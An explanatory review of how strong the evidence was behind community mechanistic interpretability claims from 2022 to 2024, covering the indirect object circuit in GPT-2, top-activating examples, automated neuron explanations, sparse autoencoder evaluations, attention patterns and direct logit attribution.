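# Standards of Evidence in Community Circuit and Feature Claims, 2022 to 2024

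## Circuit and feature claims, and who was making them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by inspecting and altering the numbers inside it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's most ambitious goal as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a format as explicit as pseudocode. Most results are much narrower, typically concerning a single behaviour of a small language model, such as how it picks between two names, or a single unit that seems to respond to one kind of text. Between 2022 and 2024, many of these claims came from independent researchers, people on training programmes, weekend hackathon teams and small nonprofits, who often published on internet forums rather than in journals. They offered very different kinds of evidence, so anyone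 who wants to rely on the results has to know what kind supports each one.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all of the claims concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position predicts the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, then converts these scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

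The residual stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps for each position in the text as it computes logits from the input. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, the list has 768 entries. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back. The final state is therefore a sum of contributions, so researchers can ask how much one part contributed. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final state into logits.

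Attention heads move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and researchers write "9.6" for head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. It takes dot products between the query at the current position and the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the results into weights that add up to 1. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much the head reads from each position. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

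Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons work within one position. Each neuron computes its activation by taking the dot product of the stream with its input weights and applying a function that maps most negative values to nearly zero. It then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream.

A feature is a property of the input that a direction, neuron or other unit inside the model is claimed to represent, such as the text being in French or the current word being a surname. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers then call it polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

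A toy case shows how superposition could work. Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions but can hold five features spaced 72 degrees apart. When the first feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the other two read −0.81, so a threshold of 0.4 removes every false reading. However, the neuron aligned with the first feature also fires weakly for both neighbours. The scheme fails when features occur together. If the first and third are both present, each reads only 0.19, while the absent second one reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat polysemantic neurons as a reason not to take the neuron as the natural unit of study. In 2023 and 2024 many researchers turned instead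 to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections claimed to carry out one behaviour. Some earlier work used the word for networks of features. The community's circuits consist mostly of attention heads, a coarser description because one head may handle many features.

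### The indirect object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object; John is the subject. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), and it comes up often in this literature. A simple rule solves it: discard the name that occurs twice and output the other. The rule works whichever name comes first, and the sentence often circulates with John first.

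Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In an invented example, suppose the right name, Mary, gets 16.0 and the wrong name, John, gets 12.5. The difference is 3.5, which makes Mary about 33 times as probable as John (*e* to the power 3.5). If disabling one attention head lowers Mary's logit to 14.0 and leaves John's unchanged, the difference falls to 1.5, so the head accounted for 2.0 of the original 3.5, or 57%. The logit difference measures only the model's preference between the two names. If both logits fell by 3, the difference would still be 3.5, even if the model now preferred some other word, such as "the".

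Across more than 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was 49%.

Most tests also need a corrupted prompt, a near copy in which the behaviour disappears. Wang and colleagues kept the template and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so nothing in it identifies one name as the answer. One way to disable a head is to replace its output with its average over many prompts. They did not use other IOI sentences as the comparison because every ordinary IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so the average would still include the information that a name was repeated, which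 the researcher wants to remove.

*Interpretability in the Wild* explains indirect object identification (IOI) with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that a name, say John, has appeared before, S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from John, and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference with all other heads disabled, but it failed the hardest test in the paper. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who did much to popularise the field, thought it was "maybe the third example" of a well understood circuit in a real model. In a post introducing *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, his filmed discussion with three of the paper's authors, he also suggested that newcomers study three-letter acronyms, the choice between "he" and "she", capital letters after full stops, and the role of the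 MLP layers in IOI. Many people took up work of this kind, and IOI became the pattern for it.

### Who made the claims, and where they published

The IOI paper came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California; one of its five authors, Jacob Steinhardt, was also at the University of California, Berkeley. In the winter of 2022–23 Redwood ran REMIX, a month-long programme whose participants tried to explain other model behaviours in the same style. Redwood wrote that the big obstacle to having many people do this research in parallel had been the lack of "a clear standard of evidence for proposed explanations of model behaviors", which led it to expect unreliable results. Its remedy was causal scrubbing, a test that by Redwood's account can reject a hypothesis but cannot confirm one.

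A second stream of work came out of SERI MATS, a programme that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative set up to bring newcomers into AI alignment research. The announcement *SERI MATS Program* offered seminars, workshops and an independent research project with a mentor, and Nanda was listed as a mentor for winter 2022. According to MATS's *Winter 2023*, 17 mentors took on 58 fellows, who spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley and ran their own study groups on mechanistic interpretability. Daniel Filan said on his podcast AXRP (2023) that Nanda was working independently at that point, and The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* reports that he was mentoring nine people at once through the programme. A year later, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, interpretability featured in 52% of the scholars' presentations. By summer 2024 MATS had become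 an independent nonprofit with about 90 scholars and 40 mentors.

Claims also came from hackathons. According to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, 147 people signed up for the first one on interpretability, in November 2022, and about 70 of them submitted 25 projects after a weekend's work. Participants rated one another's projects, and Nanda and the organiser Esben Kran chose the winners. The judges' comments were kind but sometimes pointed. One prize-winning entry, by Alex Foote, shortened the texts that activate a neuron and then varied the words in them. Nanda liked the idea but pointed out that in GPT-style models later words can't affect activations on earlier ones, so any edit after the point where the neuron fires is "totally meaningless".

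The best known hackathon result came from a later event in the series. Joseph Miller, a research engineer, and Clement Neo, a third-year undergraduate, submitted *We Discovered An Neuron* 93 seconds before the deadline. They had found one neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps the model predict the word "an". The entry won the judges' choice and scored 4.4 for reproducibility and 2.8 for generality, based on five ratings. It became a forum post in February 2023, with 143 points and 23 comments in the *Alignment Jam* listing.

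Much of the quality control for such work came from readers' votes and comments. The two main venues, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, do not require referees to approve a post before it appears. Authors there often open with an "epistemic status" line, a sentence or two on how sure they are and how much work lies behind the post ("a weekend's exploration, moderately confident"). This lets people publish small or half-finished results honestly, but readers still have to check the experiments to see whether the author's confidence is warranted.

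Some of the work later appeared at peer-reviewed workshops and conferences. Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann worked on a paper about sparse autoencoders that MATS links to its summer 2024 cohort. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists both with papers co-written with Nanda at ICML 2025, a leading conference. The line between community and academic research was therefore never sharp, and it blurred further as the field grew, by Robert Wiblin's account, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

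Much of this work relied on the same software. Nanda's library EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens, lets a user run a model such as GPT-2 and read or replace its internal activations with a few lines of code. Wang and colleagues released their experiments in a version of it, the November hackathon opened with Nanda's tutorial on it, and Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in MATS, maintained it for a time. A team with a laptop could therefore run tests in a weekend that would have taken weeks to build from scratch. This convenience is probably also part of the reason so much of the literature is about GPT-2 and short template sentences.

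### Four strengths of claim

A sentence such as "head 9.9 is a name mover" can mean several things, and the evidence it needs depends on the intended meaning. Sharkey and colleagues separate describing what a component does from validating the description, and complain that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. It helps to sort the claims by how much they assert.

The most modest claim is that a part matters for some behaviour. To support it, researchers replace a head's output with zero, an average or its value on the three-name prompt, and check whether the logit difference falls. Nanda found this evidence convincing in Miller and Neo's notebook and thought the rest weaker. A fall shows that the part matters on those prompts and under that kind of replacement, but not what the part does. The absence of a fall is harder to interpret because other heads may take over the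 job, as they did when Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Mover Heads together. This effect is now known as self-repair.

A claim that a unit responds to X means that the unit fires when X is present and doesn't fire when X is absent. Testing the second condition requires texts that nobody chose for exciting the unit, including near misses and texts on which it fires only weakly. The wording of a claim can also mislead. Miller and Neo's summary said that the neuron "encodes for" the word "an", and Nanda objected that this sounded like a neuron that fires on "an", when it fires beforehand and helps to predict it. A unit can also respond to X without affecting the output, because no later part of the model uses it, so an author who claims that the unit matters has to test that separately.

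A more ambitious claim is that a set of parts does Y *by a particular algorithm*. To support it, researchers must show that each intermediate step carries the information the account assigns to it, and that changing only that information changes the output as predicted. Wang and colleagues provided this evidence for the S-Inhibition Heads. They built prompts that altered either which name was repeated or where it first appeared, and found that both signals influence the Name Mover Heads, position more than name. They acknowledged that, for lack of time, they had not checked in the weights that the Duplicate Token Heads compare tokens in the way the account requires. They also acknowledged that they had not worked out how the induction heads, which researchers first identified for a different function, produce a position signal.

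The last claim is that nothing outside the circuit matters. The natural test is to disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives, then remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and see whether the two still match. The result depends on which components the test disables. In the IOI work, Wang and colleagues disabled only attention heads and left the MLP layers running. When they switched off all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The choice of prompts also limits the claim. If a sentence about Mary comes between the two clauses, so that both names occur twice, GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name 23% of the time. On such prompts the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which could not happen in either of the prompt sets used to find the circuit.

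## Top-activating text examples as evidence for features

The usual evidence that a unit responds to X is a list of the texts that activate it most. A researcher runs a dataset through the model, records the unit's activation at every token, ranks the texts by their highest activation and reads the top 20. If they all mention fruit, the researcher calls it a fruit unit. With a ready-made list this takes a few minutes and no code, and it often turns up things nobody would have thought to look for. But the list shows only the unit's strongest activations, so it is easy to mislabel the unit.

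A label can fit all of a neuron's top-activating texts and still miss most of its firings. Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens in a dataset of 10 million, and its top 20 texts are all about fruit. Names of fruit occur 1,500 times in the dataset, and the neuron fires on 1,200 of them. The label's precision, the share of fruit names on which the neuron fires, is 1,200 of 1,500, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the neuron's firings that are on fruit names, is 1,200 of 10,000, or 12%, so the label misses 88% of the firings. The top 20 texts don't reveal this because they are only 0.2% of the 10,000 firings.

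A neuron adds its output vector in proportion to its activation, so strong firings matter more than weak ones. If the fruit firings average 4.0 and the others 0.5, fruit accounts for 4,800 units of activation and everything else for 4,400. Even with this weighting, the label covers only 52% of the total, leaving almost half of the neuron's output unexplained.

Labels can also be too broad. Suppose another neuron fires on 900 tokens, all of them "fork", and the researcher, seeing 20 texts about laid tables, calls it a cutlery neuron. Cutlery words occur 4,000 times in the dataset. As a predictor of when the neuron fires, the label has 100% recall but only 22.5% precision, because the neuron doesn't fire on words like "knife" and "spoon". No list of top texts, however long, can expose this error, because it contains only texts on which the neuron fired. The researcher also has to check texts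 that mention other cutlery.

### Neuroscope and the "an" neuron

Many people in the community got their lists of top-activating texts from Neuroscope, a website Nanda built. It has a page for each neuron in a range of language models, showing the texts that activate that neuron most. Some of the entries are very odd, such as a neuron in a one-layer model that fires on "the" after "love", apparently in the comments on arts and crafts blogs. Nanda considered the lists useful but somewhat unreliable. He thought a consistent pattern was good evidence that a neuron responds strongly to something, but didn't show that it responds to nothing else.

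He therefore advised people to try to disprove their own labels by running the model on edited texts, including some that should not activate the neuron. These tests can still support a wrong label. For example, GPT-2 splits "Eiffel Tower" into four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Someone who finds that deleting "Eiffel" stops the neuron from activating, and that deleting all the earlier text changes nothing, will conclude that it detects the Eiffel Tower, when it might be responding only to "E", "iff" and "Tower".

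Miller and Neo's work on the "an" neuron shows what a list of top-activating examples adds to other evidence. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" when it must write the article before the noun. They couldn't get GPT-2 small to prefer "an", so they moved to GPT-2 Large, where it still took some work to find a prompt. The prompt they chose has a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%.

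"We Found An Neuron in GPT-2" first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding step to the residual stream after each layer. The difference between the logits of "an" and "a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31. The post then changed "apple" to "lemon" in the prompt, so that the model preferred "a", and used activation patching, which copies activations from the apple run into the lemon run. It measured how much of the gap in logit difference between the two runs each copy closed. Copying the whole layer 31 MLP closed 49% of the gap, while copying neuron 892 alone, one of 5,120 in that layer, closed 50%, so the layer's other neurons, taken together, contributed nothing useful on this prompt.

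They turned to Neuroscope only after that, and its top 20 texts for neuron 892 showed the neuron firing on tokens that come just before "an". Because those texts cover only the top of the neuron's activation range, the researchers also ran about 10 million tokens of mixed text through the model, sorted the activations into narrow bands, and measured how often "an" was the model's top prediction in each band. The share rose with activation, somewhat noisily, until "an" was always the top prediction. No other neuron's output weights matched the embedding of "an" as closely.

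This is much stronger evidence than the list alone, but the check on the wider dataset shows only that the model predicts "an" when the neuron fires strongly. It doesn't show how often the model predicts "an" while the neuron is quiet, which is again a question of recall, now for predictions. The paper considers it possible that the model does so, because a few other neurons also have output weights that favour "an". The model also made "an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times in the dataset, although the word occurred 12,000 times, so the neuron does not make GPT-2 Large good at predicting "an".

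In the same study, Miller and Neo searched the output weights for neurons tied to one token and found a "though" neuron in layer 28, but its plot of predictions against activation was messy. The top texts on its Neuroscope page showed that it also fires before "however", which may explain the plot. The texts thus corrected the label based on the weights. Miller and Neo then required the neuron and token to be each other's best match, and found strong correlations for the five highest-scoring pairs.

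In the comments, one reader asked the authors whether "a" against "an" was the sort of result that comes from trying many simple tasks and reporting the one that works. They replied that it was the first thing they had looked at. They accepted that the patching result establishes the neuron's importance only for that one prompt, which was why they had added the wider dataset and the weights. They weren't sure why copying layer 31 restored only half of the gap when the logit lens suggested that the layer accounted for the whole gap, and guessed that later layers shift the prediction back towards "a". They had looked only briefly at what makes the neuron fire, and no single earlier layer stood out. Their original question, how the model knows that a word like "apple" is coming, remained largely open.

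### How the apparent concept changes with the dataset

Miller and Neo drew both their top texts and their wider check from broad collections of text. A narrower dataset can mislead badly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT, a Google language model that reads whole sentences and doesn't write text. BERT's final layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for a sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and found the sentences that scored highest on it in four datasets totaling 624,712 sentences.

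"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" uses neuron 221 as its main example. On Quora questions, the sentences that activated the neuron most asked about the meaning of songs, such as ones by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, including one about a football stadium and one about the Battle of Britain. On novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have been fairly sure what the neuron did, but the answer would have depended on the list. The paper reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across its four datasets.

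In a test of how readily people see patterns, two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list held top-activating sentences or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons, 82% of the lists from random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers), and 14% of the randomly drawn lists. In another 38% of the randomly drawn lists, only one annotator saw a pattern. Many of the community's labels rest on one person's reading, and these results suggest that a person working alone would find a theme in a randomly drawn list about a third of the time (19 of 58 readings).

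Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the more surprising result, the score for random directions, mostly to the layout of BERT's vector space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along *any* direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset have little to do with the furthest in another.

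Nanda offered a different reading, in which the neuron responds to all of these things, but by different amounts. If it fired, hypothetically, at 5 for songs, 4 for dates and 3 for people emptying their pockets, the top examples would be songs in a dataset with all three, dates in Wikipedia passages without song questions, and people emptying their pockets in novels. On this account, it helps to use the model's training data, but the top examples would still be songs, and the dates and pockets would not appear.

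The result is limited evidence about the neurons the community studied, because BERT's 768 numbers are coordinates of a sentence vector, whereas an MLP neuron in GPT-2 has its own threshold and output weights. Such neurons plausibly line up with meaningful properties more often than random directions do. The BERT study also found some directions that held up. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as activation rose in all four datasets. Such pairs are rare, but chance would almost never produce them. The study recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets, which takes little work and applies to any kind of unit.

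### Scoring an explanation by simulation

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate the reading of top-activating examples. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and then score the explanations. The scoring matters more here because it replaced a reader's impression that a label looked right with a number.

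The team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the five that activated a neuron most strongly, along with the activation at each token. GPT-4 then wrote a description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only this description and other excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no match. The scoring excerpts were usually five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.

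Most scores were poor. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, and scores fell in later layers. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said most of those weren't very interesting. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of about 0.12 for randomly chosen neurons in an independent rerun, which used GPT-4 to write the explanations and a weaker model to simulate the neurons.

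Lee and colleagues also had five of the paper's authors rate explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at each neuron's displayed activations. They used neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. GPT-4's explanations from OpenAI's original prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, but explanations from that prompt scored only 0.23 in simulation on neurons chosen by the same rule. The weaker simulator explains part of the drop from OpenAI's scores, and selection may explain some of it too, since neurons picked for a high score tend to score lower the second time. Even so, the raters gave high marks to descriptions that predicted activations badly, which is a reason to distrust the feeling that a label fits.

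The OpenAI team also tried to raise the scores by choosing a better unit than the neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university class, describes the procedure. The search starts from a random direction in a layer's activations, has GPT-4 explain it, adjusts the direction to better fit the simulator's predictions, and repeats. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This is good evidence that the layer contains easily described directions, but weaker evidence that the model uses them, because the procedure optimises the reported score.

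OpenAI acknowledged that a description of what makes a neuron fire leaves out what the neuron does next. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. To test effects on the output, the team replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed, compared with the change from using the neuron's average activation. A score of 1 meant no change, and 0 meant that the explanation did no better than the average. The test took a lot of compute, so the team relied mostly on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable stand-in.

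### What a high score can hide

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the highest-scoring explanations, those at 0.8 or above. They treated each explanation as a prediction that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. To test whether the neuron fires on everything described, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether it fires on nothing else, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fires and checked whether the explanation covered them.

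Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One described as "color-related words" fired on violet and pink but not on magenta. Among these 300, higher scores from OpenAI's method did not correspond to better results on the new test (correlation −0.1).

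This test counts any activation above zero as firing, so an explanation's recall suffers as much for missing a faint response as for missing a strong one. OpenAI had claimed only that such explanations account for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. The same rule makes high precision easier to reach, since even the slightest response counts, yet neurons still failed to respond on 36% of the sentences where their explanations implied they should.

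Huang and colleagues described how a neuron's explanation can score well and still be wrong. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be given the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator does well on them. The mistake shows up only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If 1 in 1,000 excerpts contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanation can get a perfect score although half of it is false.

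"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL affect how the model uses the concepts in their GPT-4 explanations. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" correctly. If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the value from that prompt while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Similar tasks covered numbers, verbs, times and places, which account for 27% of all the explanations. In most tasks, neurons picked by their explanations changed the answers about as often as neurons picked at random. Neurons picked because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, so the concepts were present in the layers. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

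Many explanations are also too vague to test. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might include mozzarella, or pasta, or neither, so finding that a neuron doesn't activate on pasta would refute only some of these readings.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers who turned to sparse autoencoders hoped that the features would be easier to name than neurons. Each feature is a direction in a layer's activations, and its activation is how much of that direction the autoencoder uses to reconstruct a given activation vector. Researchers can therefore rank texts by a feature's activation, just as they can by a neuron's.

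A feature's page, usually called a dashboard, typically shows its top texts beside a histogram of its activations and samples from lower activation bands. The public site Neuronpedia has such pages for many models. The label at the top often comes from OpenAI's pipeline, which Johnny Lin adapted to newer models, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page. One label listed there reads "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses", above a text containing "small and medium enterprises". The label could mean the exact phrase or any talk of business, and the top text fits both.

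Samples from the lower bands are a real improvement. In the invented example of the fruit neuron, they would have turned up the 8,800 other firings almost at once. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built the same idea into automated scoring. A language model receives a feature's explanation and a set of texts, seven from each of the ten deciles of the feature's activation. Some texts have the firing tokens marked correctly and others have the wrong tokens marked, and the model judges which markings are right. In a simpler version, it judges only which texts the feature should fire on. Both methods take much less compute than simulation, which matters when there are so many features to explain. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a framework of this kind to several models and autoencoder designs.

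Precision remained hard to measure because random texts seldom contain near misses, especially for narrow features. EleutherAI considered asking a model to write texts that fit the explanation and counting how many activate the feature, but this tests recall poorly. For a feature that fires on "stop", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop", so the test would not show whether the feature fires on "won't stop". The group also considered drawing counterexamples from a feature's close neighbours, much like testing the fork neuron on spoons.

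All these methods measure how well a sentence of English predicts a feature's activations, but not whether the model had to learn anything for the feature to exist. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which can't do anything useful with text, and scored the features in the usual way. They tested a wide range of sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, the features' explanation scores were similar to those from trained models, as were the autoencoders' reconstruction scores, which measure how faithfully they reproduce the activations.

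An autoencoder can easily find a feature for the word "file" in a random transformer, and GPT-4 can describe it perfectly, because the transformer still gives each token its own vector and any one token is rare. Researchers who inspected a randomised model's features by eye found many like this, for tokens such as "span", "file" and the full stop. They could make little sense of the rest, which fired on seemingly arbitrary bits of computer code or mathematical typesetting. They concluded that training adds structure beyond the distribution of tokens.

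The paper alarmed some forum users. One asked, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, alluding to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because it skipped a statistical correction. Someone replied that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the result valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. The person replying wasn't very surprised either way, and thought that autoencoders probably learn features of the data more than features of the model.

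That reply is correct but incomplete. The finding shows that a high average score can't distinguish a model that has learned something from one that hasn't, which is what many people wanted to use the score for. It doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, and recommended routine randomised baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is. A feature for sarcasm would be much harder to find in a random network than one for "file".

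Later work randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and came equally close on two other standard tests, one of which edits the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can apparently reconstruct activations fairly well, using features people find easy to describe, without having found the features that produced them.

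The other scores people use to compare autoencoders also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, and checked them against known answers on synthetic autoencoders. He concluded that two of the measures should not be used at all. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) proposed judging autoencoders on a specific task, against features built with knowledge of the concepts the task needs. This gives a clear standard, but only when the researcher already knows those concepts. Someone using a dashboard to find out what an unfamiliar feature does has no such set of features to compare it with.

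## Attention patterns, output attribution and weights

Researchers describe neurons and autoencoder features with lists of top-activating texts. For an attention head, the closest equivalent is the attention pattern, which shows how much the head reads from each earlier position. A researcher runs a sentence through the model, plots the pattern as a grid and looks for regularities, such as every token reading from the one before it. Two other kinds of evidence, which the IOI work used alongside attention patterns, also leave the model running as normal. Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output raises the scores of particular tokens, and weight analysis uses the head's matrices to determine what it would do on any input.

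### Where a head reads from

Wang and colleagues first found by intervention that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small directly raise the score of the correct name. They then looked at attention patterns and found that at the final "to", where the model has to produce "Mary", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Attention spread evenly over the example sentence's 14 tokens would put about 0.07 on each. They called these heads Name Mover Heads because the heads appeared to move the name to that position.

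An attention pattern doesn't show what a head does with the information it reads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the names in the same way as the three Name Mover Heads, but they write in the opposite direction and lower the correct name's score. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads. Someone who had only the attention patterns would have put all five heads in one group.

The pattern also doesn't show what information is stored at the position a head attends to. The S-Inhibition Heads give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John", but they mainly pass on the position of the *first* "John" rather than the name itself. Earlier heads have written that position into the residual stream at the second "John". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about small models, where the purpose of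 a head that attends to the previous token becomes clear only when a later head uses the earlier head's output.

A head can also attend strongly to a token and move very little from it. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to a default token, such as the first one, when nothing in the text matches the pattern they respond to, and that the value vector there tends to be small. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a value vector of length 0.1 and 0.1 on one of length 5, the first contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second one of length 0.5. They therefore plotted the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, which is easy to compute and corrects this error but not the other two.

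### Direct logit attribution

Because the final state is a sum, researchers can convert each head's output into logits separately, using a single run of the model. In the IOI task, they project a head's output at the last position onto the unembedding directions for "Mary" and "John" and subtract the second projection from the first. The result is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. In a hypothetical case with a difference of 3.5, two heads might contribute 2.5 and 1.8, a negative head −1.6, and everything else 0.8.

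Wang and colleagues tested whether the Name Mover Heads copy what they attend to. They plotted each head's attention to a name against how far its output pointed towards that name, and found a correlation above 0.81 (500 samples). The more a head attended to a name, the more it promoted that name, as copying would produce. They noted that their figures were not properly scaled, because GPT-2 normalises its final state just before the unembedding. Approximate corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

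Output attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A head that works by influencing later heads can matter a great deal and still get a low score. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the heads with large direct effects were all in the last few layers, and the S-Inhibition Heads, in layers 7 and 8, were not among them.

Direct attribution can also credit a head that contributed nothing to the answer. It treats whatever a head writes as if it reached the end of the model intact, but later components can remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this removal in 2021 and suggested that it frees space in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, showed a clear case in gelu-4l, a four-layer model that Nanda had trained. They began the work in 2023 at MATS and ARENA, a training course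 for alignment engineers.

Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a head's output remains at each later layer with a projection ratio, (a · b) / |b|², where b is the head's output and a is the residual stream. A ratio of 1 means all of the output remains, and 0 means none does. For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote roughly the negative of head 0.2's output and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped the layer 2 heads from reading head 0.2's output, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the removal depended on what head 0.2 had written.

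They then wrote prompts on which attribution would go wrong. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. Attribution credits head 0.2 with promoting "bottom". But the head's attribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with 300 unrelated texts, so its output points towards "bottom" whatever the text. The same swap sharply changed the attribution of the four heads with the highest attribution on each prompt, as it should for heads that respond to the text.

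The sum over all heads would still be correct, because the erasing heads get negative credit that offsets part of head 0.2's, about 61% on average on ordinary training text. The error comes from reading one head's attribution by itself. Janiak and colleagues recommended adding activation patching and using prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push towards one word averages out. They studied one head in one small model, and how common such erasure is elsewhere remains open. Still, their check of feeding the head unrelated text takes little effort, and anyone publishing a list of attributions could run it.

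### Reading the weights

Attention patterns and attribution depend on the sentences the researcher chose. A head's weights are the same for every input, so they can support broader claims. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's matrices divide into two circuits that researchers can study separately. The QK circuit combines the query and key matrices and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head writes when it attends there.

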